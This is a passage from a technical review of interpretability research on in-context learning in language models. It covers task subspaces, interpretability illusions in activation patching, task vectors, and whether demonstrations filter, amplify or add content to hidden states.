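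A translation task separates the task from the answer somewhat better. The demonstrations translated English words into French or Spanish without naming the language, so the task is choosing the language and the answer is a particular word. Patching a 92-dimensional subspace gave 29.6% accuracy, compared with 52.6% for the whole state. In the swap test, the subspace switched the language rule in 65–67% of cases, close to the 72% for the whole state. We would expect these results if the subspace held the language better than the word, and they are the best evidence in the paper for a task representation.

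A more decisive test would take the patch from a clean prompt with the same relation but a different query. If the model then answered its own query correctly, that would mean the subspace carries the task. If it gave the other query's answer, the subspace carries only the answer. Hendel and colleagues' experiment with capitals had this design, but they inserted whole states. The patch would also have to be applied at an earlier layer, because after layer 30 the model has little computation left to look up a new answer.

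### One or two dimensions for logical judgement

Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, found much smaller subspaces in earlier layers and checked directly whether these held only the output labels. The models had to judge short arguments and answer 1 for valid or 2 for invalid. For example, "If the desk is cool, it is pink; the desk is pink; so the desk is cool" is invalid. The prompt gave a written instruction but no demonstrations, so the results concern how models represent a task in general, not what demonstrations add.

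For each layer and rank, the researchers searched for the subspace that best preserved the model's output probabilities when they kept only that subspace at every token. They replaced the rest of the hidden state with its average over unrelated text, and they didn't use the correct answers in the search. A rank-2 subspace at layer 22 of Qwen3-8B and a rank-1 subspace at layer 21 of Gemma-4-12B were enough to nearly preserve accuracy. Averaged over the two models, accuracy was 97–99% with the full state and 96–99% with only the subspace, including on arguments with new wordings and with made-up words.

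Removing the same subspace reduced accuracy to 50–51%. The researchers optimised the subspace only for keeping, so removing it is a separate test. They counted any answer other than 1 or 2 as wrong, so this score suggests that the models still used the permitted labels but could no longer pick the right one.

The control tasks included factual questions, recalling words from a list, naming the ink colour of a colour word, and one-digit multiplication. Removing the subspace barely changed accuracy on these tasks, while keeping only the subspace reduced it to chance or below. However, both interventions impaired performance on a related task, multi-step deduction about invented categories. The subspace is therefore useful for more than the arguments used to find it, but it isn't sufficient for longer reasoning.

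Most of the control tasks also used the labels 1 and 2. Removing the subspace at the middle layers didn't reduce accuracy on the factual questions, which suggests that the subspace there carries more than the choice between these labels. At the last layer tested in Qwen3-8B, removal reduced accuracy on factual questions with the labels 1 and 2 to zero, but had no effect on the same questions with the labels A and B. The late subspace therefore carries the output label rather than the logical judgement. This strengthens the concern about Tang and colleagues' subspace, which they also found near the end of the network.

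Kean and Boix-Adsera describe the subspace as part of core machinery for logic. A simpler possibility is that it holds the model's verdict on whether an argument is valid. That verdict needs only one number, and simple classifiers could read an argument's validity almost perfectly from Qwen3-8B's states by layer 21. In Gemma-4-12B, however, the states still cluster by argument form at about the layer of the intervention, so the model may make some of the judgement later.

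The projection applies at every token, so a rank-2 subspace passes two numbers per token to the later layers, or 120 numbers for a 60-token prompt. The ranks are upper bounds on the smallest sufficient rank, since the search could have missed a smaller subspace.

The study also gives an extreme example of how variance can differ from usefulness. From layer 6 of Qwen3-8B onwards, a single coordinate accounts for 99.98% of the variance across tokens, largely because of huge values at the first token. This would make the effective dimension of these states almost exactly 1. But the subspaces that preserved logical judgement in the later layers overlapped with this coordinate no more than expected by chance.

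### Concept and token maps in Llama-2-7B

Another way to find relevant directions is to use the model's weights. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) used two kinds of induction head in Llama-2-7B: concept heads, which copy a word's meaning, and token heads, which copy its exact spelling. Each head has a matrix that determines what it extracts from a hidden state and adds to the residual stream. The researchers summed these matrices over the top 80 heads of each kind to make a concept map and a token map.

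They then tested word analogies. If the states encode countries and capitals consistently, taking the state for Athens, subtracting the state for Greece and adding the state for China should give a result closest to the state for Beijing. The concept map raised accuracy on such analogies from 47% with raw states to 80%. The token map worked better for changes in spelling, such as from "code" to "coding".

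Each map is the sum of 80 heads' matrices and has full rank, although a single head's matrix has a rank of at most 128. When Feucht and colleagues kept only the largest singular values, accuracy held up with as few as 256 of 4,096 dimensions.

This supports the idea that irrelevant information can hide a relationship between hidden states. But the maps also rescale the directions they keep, so part of the improvement may come from amplifying meaning rather than discarding spelling. The analogies are also calculated from stored states, and the results aren't fed back into the model, so the experiment doesn't show that the model itself filters its states this way.

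### Subspaces that use an idle pathway

An intervention can change a model's answer in the expected way without revealing how the model normally works. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a tiny network that turns a number x into three hidden units, h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first unit is disconnected, since it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, since it is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed. Only the third carries x to the output.

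The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the first two units. Patching along v from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the state to (3, 2, 1) and the output to 5. The runs differ along v because the disconnected unit's value differs, and the patch adds half of that difference to the dormant unit.

The other two interventions also fail to detect the problem. With x = 1 and a reference state of zero, keeping only v gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the output is still 1. Removing v gives (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls to 0. In all three tests, v gives the same results as the unit that actually produces the output.

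In a network this small, the distinction depends partly on the choice of coordinates, because rotating the hidden layer can make v the working unit. Makelov and colleagues point this out and looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, where the parts belong to different components. The model had to complete sentences such as one in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands something to someone. It should answer "Mary", the name that appears only once. They trained a direction to make the model behave as if the two names had appeared in the opposite order. The table shows how much each patch reduced the correct name's lead in score, where 100% means that the lead disappears.

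| Part patched | Feed-forward block, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Patching the trained direction in the feed-forward block had a large effect, even though patching the whole block slightly helped the model. Removing the part of the direction that the block's output weights can't read eliminated most of this effect. In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects. Information can bypass a feed-forward block, but Makelov and colleagues argue that patches in the residual stream are less prone to this problem because every earlier contribution to the last token's state has to pass through the stream at that point.

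Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such cases as ordinary facts about how networks distribute information. They apply the test in the table's last row to the working unit of the tiny network, and it flags this genuine direction as illusory. Removing the disconnected part of the direction (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this vector has only 20% of the original effect.

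This result depends on the vector's length. Patching normally uses a vector of length 1, and rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length restores the full effect. Wu and colleagues incorrectly state that rescaling would widen the gap. But they are right that the test can't distinguish the misleading direction v from the working unit in this network, even after rescaling. Only one direction affects the network's output, so v and the working unit both reduce to it and both pass the test.

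They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because patching the trained feed-forward direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to the answer, so one that closes nearly half the score gap is important even if patching it alone rarely changes the answer.

### When a part does more than the whole

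*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) gives a general way to recognise such results. Let Δ be the difference between the states in the two runs, and let g be the gradient of the output score with respect to the state. For small changes, patching a subspace changes the score by g·PΔ, and patching its complement changes it by g·(I − P)Δ. These add up to g·Δ, the effect of patching the whole state. A subspace can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if its complement changes the score in the opposite direction. In the feed-forward example, the complement would have to contribute about −55%.

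Training can produce this excess by combining a direction that varies between the runs with one that affects the output. Suppose Δ = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1), so patching the whole state has an effect of 1. Patching along the direction halfway between Δ and g has an effect of 1.21, because it moves the state by 0.35 along the second coordinate, where the two runs do not differ.

Tanyel and Ayvaz trained single directions in six small models to make a chosen answer more likely. The trained direction had a significantly larger effect than the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. Just before the output, where they tested fourteen models, the direction's median effect was 1.6 to 3.0 times as large as the whole state's, depending on the model. When they instead trained the direction to match the whole state's effect, the median result just before the output was within 3% of that effect. Most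 of the excess therefore came from the training objective. They recommend reporting the whole state's effect alongside any learned subspace.

By this check, Tang and colleagues' result is reasonable, since their subspace gave 60.5% accuracy, below the 65.5% from the whole state. They found the subspace from covariances rather than by training for a larger effect. Kean and Boix-Adsera trained on the model's output, but to match the intact model rather than exceed it. Both studies worked in the residual stream. These are good reasons to trust the two results, although neither study traced which components write to its subspace and which later ones read from it.

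Another safeguard is to find subspaces without using the model's output, so that the search cannot inflate the effects later measured by patching. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) does this by rotating the hidden states and splitting the coordinates into groups so that each state has a close neighbour within every group. Huang and Hahn then patched each group in GPT-2 Small, using tasks whose mechanisms earlier research had already mapped. On a scale from 0 (effects spread evenly over all groups) to 1 (effects concentrated in one), their split averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for the best alternative split and 0.21 for a random one.

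### Compressing hidden states during training

Small subspaces also have a practical use. When a model is too large for one device, engineers can split its layers across several. Each device then sends hidden states to the next and receives gradients back, which is very slow over an ordinary internet connection.

The method in *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) trains a model so that each hidden state has the form h = e + s. The vector e is fixed and depends only on the token and its position, so every device can look it up. The rest, s, lies in a k-dimensional subspace with a basis U that all the devices share. A device sends only the k numbers Uᵀs, and the next one calculates e + U(Uᵀs), which equals h exactly. The same projection compresses the gradients.

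This works because Ramasinghe and colleagues restrict the output matrices of every attention and feed-forward block to the shared subspace throughout training, while letting the subspace rotate slowly. They compressed the hidden states by up to 99%, which reduces 4,096 coordinates to about 41 numbers sent per token. Models trained over 80-megabit connections learned as well as models trained over 100-gigabit ones. An ordinary model doesn't have this exact structure, so applying the same projection to its hidden states would lose information.

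The compression depends on all the output matrices using the same subspace, so lowering the rank of each matrix would not be enough. Suppose a model has 32 layers, each with two output matrices of rank 41. If every matrix used its own subspace, their outputs could together span 64 × 41 = 2,624 dimensions, and a device might have to send that many numbers per token. The hidden states still have a high rank because of the fixed part e, and the matrices that read from the residual stream have no rank restriction.

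## Filtering, amplification or new content

The case for filtering consists of three claims: a query's hidden state contains the answer even without demonstrations, demonstrations lower the share of variance outside the task subspace, and this lower share makes the model more accurate. The first claim holds only in some tasks. Measurements by Cho and colleagues support the second, but amplification or new content would produce the same shares. Their experiments don't isolate the effect of the shares on accuracy.

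### What the zero-shot state contains

For a film review, the zero-shot state already distinguishes positive from negative, and for "Donald Trump, label:" the word "Male" was already among the model's top candidates. But the correct answer also depends on which label the prompt gives each class. Gao and Gao used made-up labels, such as "foo" after compliments and "bar" after complaints. Swapping them throughout the prompt reverses the correct answer, and it shifted the models' log-odds between the two labels by 4.9 to 7.2 nats (each nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7). The zero-shot state is the same under both labelings, so it cannot determine which word is right.

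Gao and Gao also traced how the models solve this task. About twenty heads in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B copy the class of each demonstration's sentence to the label token after it. At the end of the query, about ninety heads in the upper layers attend to the labels whose stored class matches the query's, and copy those labels. Replacing one demonstration's sentence with a sentence of the other class moved the answer by 2.87 nats, compared with 0.08 for a different sentence of the same class and length. The label is therefore new content, but the model selects it using the query's class, which is already in the zero-shot state.

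Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, used two tasks on which models perform at chance level without demonstrations. In one, the model must infer an arithmetic operation from examples. Chance-level accuracy on this task doesn't rule out filtering, because the state for two numbers could contain their sum, difference and product, and the demonstrations could select one. In the other task, made-up words stand for real ones, such as "blimontar glemorax" for "red hat". These meanings exist only in the prompt, so the query's own state can't contain them.

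In the task designed for *From Copying to Composition* (2026), no single demonstration contains the answer either. Each prompt gives new endings to four features and shows three of the four possible combinations. In one example, "big one zud" becomes "zud-or-um", and the correct answer for a big, plural "wug" is "wug-or-nak". Copying the endings of the closest demonstration would give "wug-or-um". To answer correctly, a model must combine endings from different demonstrations, which it cannot do by filtering the query or copying one example.

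### Three changes with the same variance shares

The next calculation starts with states that have unit variance in each of 100 directions, only one of which matters for the task. Each change in the table raises that direction's share of the variance from 1% to 50.5%.

| Change | Variance in the relevant direction | Variance in each other direction | Total variance | Relevant share | Participation ratio |
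|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 100 | 1% | 100 |
| Amplification: multiply the relevant variance by 101 | 101 | 1 | 200 | 50.5% | 3.9 |
| Filtering: divide the other 99 variances by 101 | 1 | 0.0099 | 1.98 | 50.5% | 3.9 |
| Writing in: add +10 or −10 depending on the class | 101 | 1 | 200 | 50.5% | 3.9 |

Amplification produces the same variances as the earlier two-class example, so the participation ratio is again 3.9. Dividing all 100 variances by 101 gives the filtered spectrum, which has the same ratio because scaling every variance equally doesn't change it. The calculation for writing in new content assumes that the two classes are equally common and that the original component is unrelated to them, so the added variance is 100.

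Eccentricity and covariance flux are both shares, so neither shows which change occurred. Absolute variances distinguish filtering from amplification, because the total falls to 2% of its original value in the filtering case and doubles in the amplification case. Researchers would need to report the variance inside and outside the subspace separately, at the same layer and before normalisation.

Distinguishing amplification from new content requires comparing each query's old and new components. Amplification multiplies each query's original component by about 10, so the old and new components have a correlation of 1. In the example where new content is written in, the new component depends mostly on the copied label, and the correlation is only 0.1. Real demonstrations also add their own variation, so this comparison would work best with several sets of demonstrations per query.

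### What later layers receive

As explained earlier, normalisation gives the next block nearly the same input after filtering as after amplification, and in this calculation the inputs are identical. Amplification multiplies the relevant component of each state by √101, about 10, while filtering divides every other component by the same number. Each filtered state is therefore the amplified state scaled down by that factor, and normalisation removes the difference in length.

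The equivalence doesn't extend to later blocks, because the model adds each block's output to the state at its original length. The typical length is 14.1 after amplification and 1.4 after filtering, so an output of length 2, perpendicular to the state, would turn the amplified state by 8° and the filtered one by 55°.

The mean state shared by all the prompts also matters, although centring removes it from the variance calculations. If it has length 30, the typical lengths become 33.2 with amplification and 30.0 with filtering, and normalisation no longer cancels the difference. After rescaling to length 1, the relevant component has a standard deviation of 0.30 with amplification and 0.03 with filtering. The two changes give the next block nearly the same input only if the shared mean is small compared with the variation around it.

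### Low variance and lost information

A direction can lose nearly all its variance without losing any information. For example, a component might average +1 for presidents and −1 for everyone else, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. If the groups are equally common, the best threshold classifies 84% of people correctly. Dividing the component by 10 doesn't change this accuracy, because the gap between the averages and the spread within each group shrink by the same factor. But if later blocks add unrelated variation with a standard deviation of 1 along the same direction, accuracy falls to 54%.

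To show that demonstrations remove information, researchers would need to train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict an attribute irrelevant to the task from hidden states. For example, they could give a model demonstrations labeled by sex and test whether a probe can still predict each person's profession. They would have to retrain the probe for each number of demonstrations, since a probe trained on zero-shot states could fail simply because the states had shifted. Cho and colleagues don't report this test, and no one appears to have published one for in-context learning.

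The closest evidence comes from two other kinds of probe. Jiao and colleagues trained probes to detect each possible rule, then corrupted one demonstration so that it followed the wrong rule. The probes detected both rules, most clearly in the early and middle layers, although most demonstrations followed the correct one. On the arithmetic task, when the corruption turned a right answer into a wrong one, the new answer matched the wrong rule 81% of the time in Qwen3-4B and 71% in Llama-3.2-3B. The models hadn't filtered out the wrong rule, but that rule came from a demonstration rather than the query.

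*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) tested prompts that told models not to mention a concept. The concept was easier to read from the last token's hidden state than in prompts without it (a standardised difference of 0.72), even when the models did not mention it. A model can therefore keep content out of its answer without removing it from the hidden state. Telling a model to avoid a concept may make that concept more prominent, so the result may not apply to attributes that demonstrations leave unmentioned.

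A probe may decode information that the model doesn't use. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) finds that, during in-context learning, a probe can decode the task from states where an intervention doesn't change the model's behavior. A full test of filtering would therefore check both whether a probe can still decode the irrelevant attribute and whether altering that attribute still affects the answer.

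### Whether the lower share causes the gain

Removing the denoising heads lowers accuracy, but these heads do more than change the variance shares, so the experiment doesn't show that the change in shares caused the drop. Accuracy can also rise without any change in the shares. Adding one fixed vector to every zero-shot state raised accuracy without changing the covariance at that layer, and written instructions raised it while barely affecting eccentricity or flux. A direction with a small share of the variance can still be important, since Guda found that disturbing the low-variance remainder can make a model's output incoherent.

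A more direct experiment would shrink the irrelevant components of the zero-shot states to the size they have with demonstrations and leave everything else unchanged. The reverse experiment would restore those components to their zero-shot size in the states from a prompt with demonstrations. If accuracy didn't change in either case, the irrelevant components' lower share with demonstrations would be a by-product of whatever makes the model accurate.

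### Recognition heads and choice heads

To find the recognition and choice heads described earlier, Yang, Cho and Inoue gave every head two scores. Let a be a head's output at the last token and Q the projector onto the space spanned by the labels' unembedding vectors. The scores are:

recognition score = |Qa|

choice score = average over wrong labels y of a·(u(correct) − u(y)) / |Qa|

For each dataset, they summed the scores over 50 prompts with eight demonstrations each. All seven datasets are classification tasks, and the six models have 3 to 34 billion parameters.

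They also repeated their head-removal experiments with demonstrations damaged in two ways. First, they scrambled the letters of each text (so that "I like it" becomes "tkl iieI"), which left the labels intact but removed any usable connection between texts and labels. Removing the choice heads then made little difference, but removing the recognition heads was still very harmful. When they instead kept the texts and replaced the labels with arbitrary ones such as 0 and 1, the pattern reversed.

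The result with arbitrary labels is puzzling if recognition heads copy whatever labels the prompt contains. The researchers selected these heads using the original labels, but a general copying head should also be needed for the labels 0 and 1. At least some of the selected heads may therefore be biased towards particular words. The models may also have been less accurate with arbitrary labels to begin with, and so had less accuracy to lose.

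Recognition heads attend more to the demonstration labels, and adding their outputs to a hidden state moves it towards the space spanned by the label vectors. These heads mostly add new content. Choice heads attend more to the query, and their outputs move the state towards the correct label without bringing it closer to that space overall. This resembles amplification, because the heads use the query's content to favour one label.

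The choice heads also resemble the denoising heads. Both sets vary considerably between datasets, and the denoising head that Cho and colleagues examined most closely attends to the query's sentiment words. Both studies include Llama 3-8B, so comparing their lists of heads for that model would show whether the two sets largely overlap.

The choice score ignores the size of a head's contribution, so a head that adds a component of 0.1 pointing exactly towards the correct label outranks a head that adds 10 in a slightly worse direction. This weakness may be one reason adding the choice heads' outputs to zero-shot states improved classification less than adding the recognition heads' outputs.

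### Stronger signals through the same heads

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) studies prompts made of arbitrary words in the pattern ABA or ABB. After some examples, the model sees a new pair, A and B, and must repeat the correct one. Earlier research traced this ability to three groups of attention heads. Abstraction heads represent each word by its role in the pattern, symbolic induction heads predict the next role, and retrieval heads find the word with that role.

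Gemma 2-2B's accuracy rose from 17% with one example to 99% with ten, and the effect of individual heads on the answer grew up to eightfold. Some growth is inevitable, because a head that conveys the rule can have a large effect only when the model's answers depend on the rule. The model relied on largely the same heads as examples accumulated, which is more informative than the growth.

Wessel then removed all the examples and inserted the outputs of 16 heads from a ten-example prompt with the same query. Accuracy rose from 1% to 56% for ABA and from 8% to 73% for ABB. The model answered the same query with A or B depending on which pattern the ten-example prompt had followed.

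Wessel calls this amplification because the examples strengthen the signal through heads that already exist. Under the definitions used here, though, it is mainly writing in new content. The query alone fits both patterns equally well, so its hidden state can't contain a weak version of the correct rule. The examples supply the rule, and the retrieval heads use it to select a word already in the query.

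In another experiment, the inserted rule depended heavily on those later heads. Adding a function vector to the bare query raised accuracy on ABA to 86%, but only to 13% when Wessel disabled the retrieval heads. The vector was 25 times the heads' average combined output, so the retrieval heads may respond differently to a signal of normal strength.

### Writers and cancellers

Wang found heads that push against the correct label in three Pythia models (410 million to 1.4 billion parameters), and other heads in the same models support it. Each prompt had four pairs of numbers labeled A or B by a hidden rule. One family of rules compared the pair's sum with a threshold, such as A if the sum exceeds 7, and a second depended on whether the sum was divisible by a certain number.

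Wang first shortlisted heads that contributed strongly to the label scores or whose contributions depended on the demonstration labels, then measured each head's direct effect in pairs of prompts with the same query but different rules. Across the six combinations of model and rule family, this gave 54 writers, which support the correct label, and 27 cancellers, which oppose it. Some heads are counted more than once.

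In the smallest model, on the first family of rules, removing the writer heads lowered the correct label's lead by 0.25 nats, and removing the canceller heads raised it by 0.29 nats. Removing both groups together had almost no effect. Studies that remove many heads at once could therefore miss large, opposing contributions.

Heads that subtract are therefore not necessarily filtering, and a head's role can change with the task. One group of cancellers in the smallest model supported the correct answer when the task was giving antonyms, where removing the group lowered that answer's score by 1.56, but still opposed the correct answer when the task was naming capitals.

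Removing cancellers may have raised accuracy partly by making the models favour the more common label. The intact models answered only 55–61% of the queries correctly. If the rules and number pairs are all equally likely, always choosing the more common label would be right about 61% of the time for the first family and 71% for the divisibility rules.

Replacing the writers' outputs with their averages, instead of zeros, raised accuracy on the divisibility rules in all three models, including from 54.6% to 63.4% in Pythia-1B. This is another reason for caution, because the increase is unexpected if the writers support the correct answer, although the correct label's average lead did fall. The opposing effects of individual heads are better established than the benefit of removing them.

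### Task vectors and two-way maps

Hendel and colleagues replaced the last token's state with a task vector, while Todd and colleagues (2024) added one to it. Replacement discards everything the state held about the query, but addition can preserve all of it. Both methods can work, so a model can sometimes do a task without first having irrelevant information removed from that state.

The rank-one limit mentioned earlier follows from a proposal in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* that an inserted task vector acts as a single demonstration, formed as a weighted sum of the original ones. Let the columns of X and Y be the demonstrations' inputs and outputs, and let β contain the weights. In a simplified transformer, the combined demonstration has input Xβ and output Yβ, and the model estimates the task as the matrix

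W = Yβ(Xβ)ᵀ

This matrix has rank one because it sends every input to a multiple of Yβ, so it can't swap two items unless they are equal or opposite. If W sends x to y and y to x, both vectors lie on the same line, so y = cx. Applying W twice multiplies x by c² and must also return x, so c is 1 or −1.

The researchers tested this limit in Llama-7B by mixing each task with its reverse. In the mixed letter task, for example, the model must capitalise lowercase letters and put capitals in lowercase.

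| Task | Task vector, forward | Task vector, reverse | Task vector, mixed | Ordinary demonstrations, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase to uppercase | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| English to French | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Singular to plural | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

Task vectors work well on one-to-one maps in either direction but do much worse when the directions are mixed. Antonyms can be mixed if opposite words have opposite vectors, and accuracy on them was 0.73 with a task vector, compared with 0.83 with ordinary demonstrations.

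Taken literally, however, the theory also rules out the one-way tasks. If every output is a multiple of the same vector, only two tokens can ever have the highest score, one for positive multiples and one for negative. Yet the task vector capitalised letters with 91% accuracy. The model's weights must already contain the map between lowercase and uppercase letters, and the vector only selects it. A mixed task requires choosing a direction for each query, and one averaged vector may fail to specify both.

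### Learning without copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested whether in-context learning depends on copying by discouraging copying during training. They trained two models, each with 1 billion parameters, on the same text. For one model, they ignored the prediction error on any token that completed a pair of tokens seen earlier in the text. This excluded 31.7% of the tokens and cut the model's accuracy at repeating random sequences by 66% relative to the ordinary model.

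They then tested both models on 34 tasks that normally require a new answer, such as naming a country's capital. Some tasks have few possible answers, so they also ran a version in which no demonstration had the same answer as the query.

| Tasks | Answers in demonstrations | Ordinary model | Model trained with less copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 34 tasks | Unrestricted | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| All 34 tasks | Correct answer excluded | 15.1% | 22.1% |
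| Three sentence-level tasks | Unrestricted | 39.2% | 9.4% |
| Three sentence-level tasks | Correct answer excluded | 4.7% | 18.1% |

The model trained with less copying did about as well on average as the ordinary model, so strong copying isn't necessary for this kind of in-context learning. The ordinary model's accuracy on the sentence-level tasks mostly depended on the correct answer appearing in the demonstrations. But the scores are low, and the main comparison uses only one training run per model.

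The results don't show that the model trained with less copying relies on filtering. It still developed function-vector heads, which remained important for the tasks. It may also have learned from this training to avoid repeating words, which would help when no demonstration contains the correct answer. This would explain why its accuracy on the sentence-level tasks nearly doubled in that setting.

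### Predictions of each account

The table lists what we would expect if each account described the only mechanism. The percentages in the last row are averages over six classification datasets for Llama 3.2-1B, whose zero-shot accuracy was 1.0%.

| Account | Correct label absent | Arbitrary symbols as labels | One-to-one maps | Written instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Works if the query already suggests the label | Fails, since the query has no link to the symbol | No removal, if the argument by Cho and colleagues is right | Lower the irrelevant share whenever they help |
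| Amplification | Works if the query already suggests the label | Fails for the same reason | Works for facts the model knows | Work by strengthening the same content |
| Copying labels | Fails | Works | Fails unless a demonstration has the same answer | Help only if they list the labels |
| Adding a task vector | Works for familiar tasks | Works only if the vector also holds the new mapping | Works one way, fails with both directions mixed | Work if they produce a similar vector |
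| Recognition and choice heads | Right kind of word, but a weaker choice | Works, with a harder choice | Unclear, since there is no fixed label set | Help recognition if they list the labels |
| Observed | 14.5%, compared with 71.0% for ordinary demonstrations | Works, but less well than ordinary labels | Works, including many mixed tasks | 13.3%, or 24.1% with a list of labels |

No single mechanism fits every column. Demonstrations do more than remove or strengthen what the query already contains, because symbol labels require content from the demonstrations. Copying labels can't be the only mechanism either, because it doesn't explain the cases with absent labels or one-to-one maps.

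Copied content and existing knowledge can both contribute to one answer. When Gao and Gao used meaningful words as labels, the same kinds of head carried the part of the model's preference that followed the demonstrations, while the part that followed the words' ordinary meanings came from outside this circuit.

In a film-review task, recognition heads could add the label words while choice heads strengthened the effect of the query's sentiment. Both changes would enlarge the task-relevant components, and normalisation would then shrink everything else relative to them. This would produce the fall in the irrelevant share that Cho and colleagues observed, even if no head subtracted anything.
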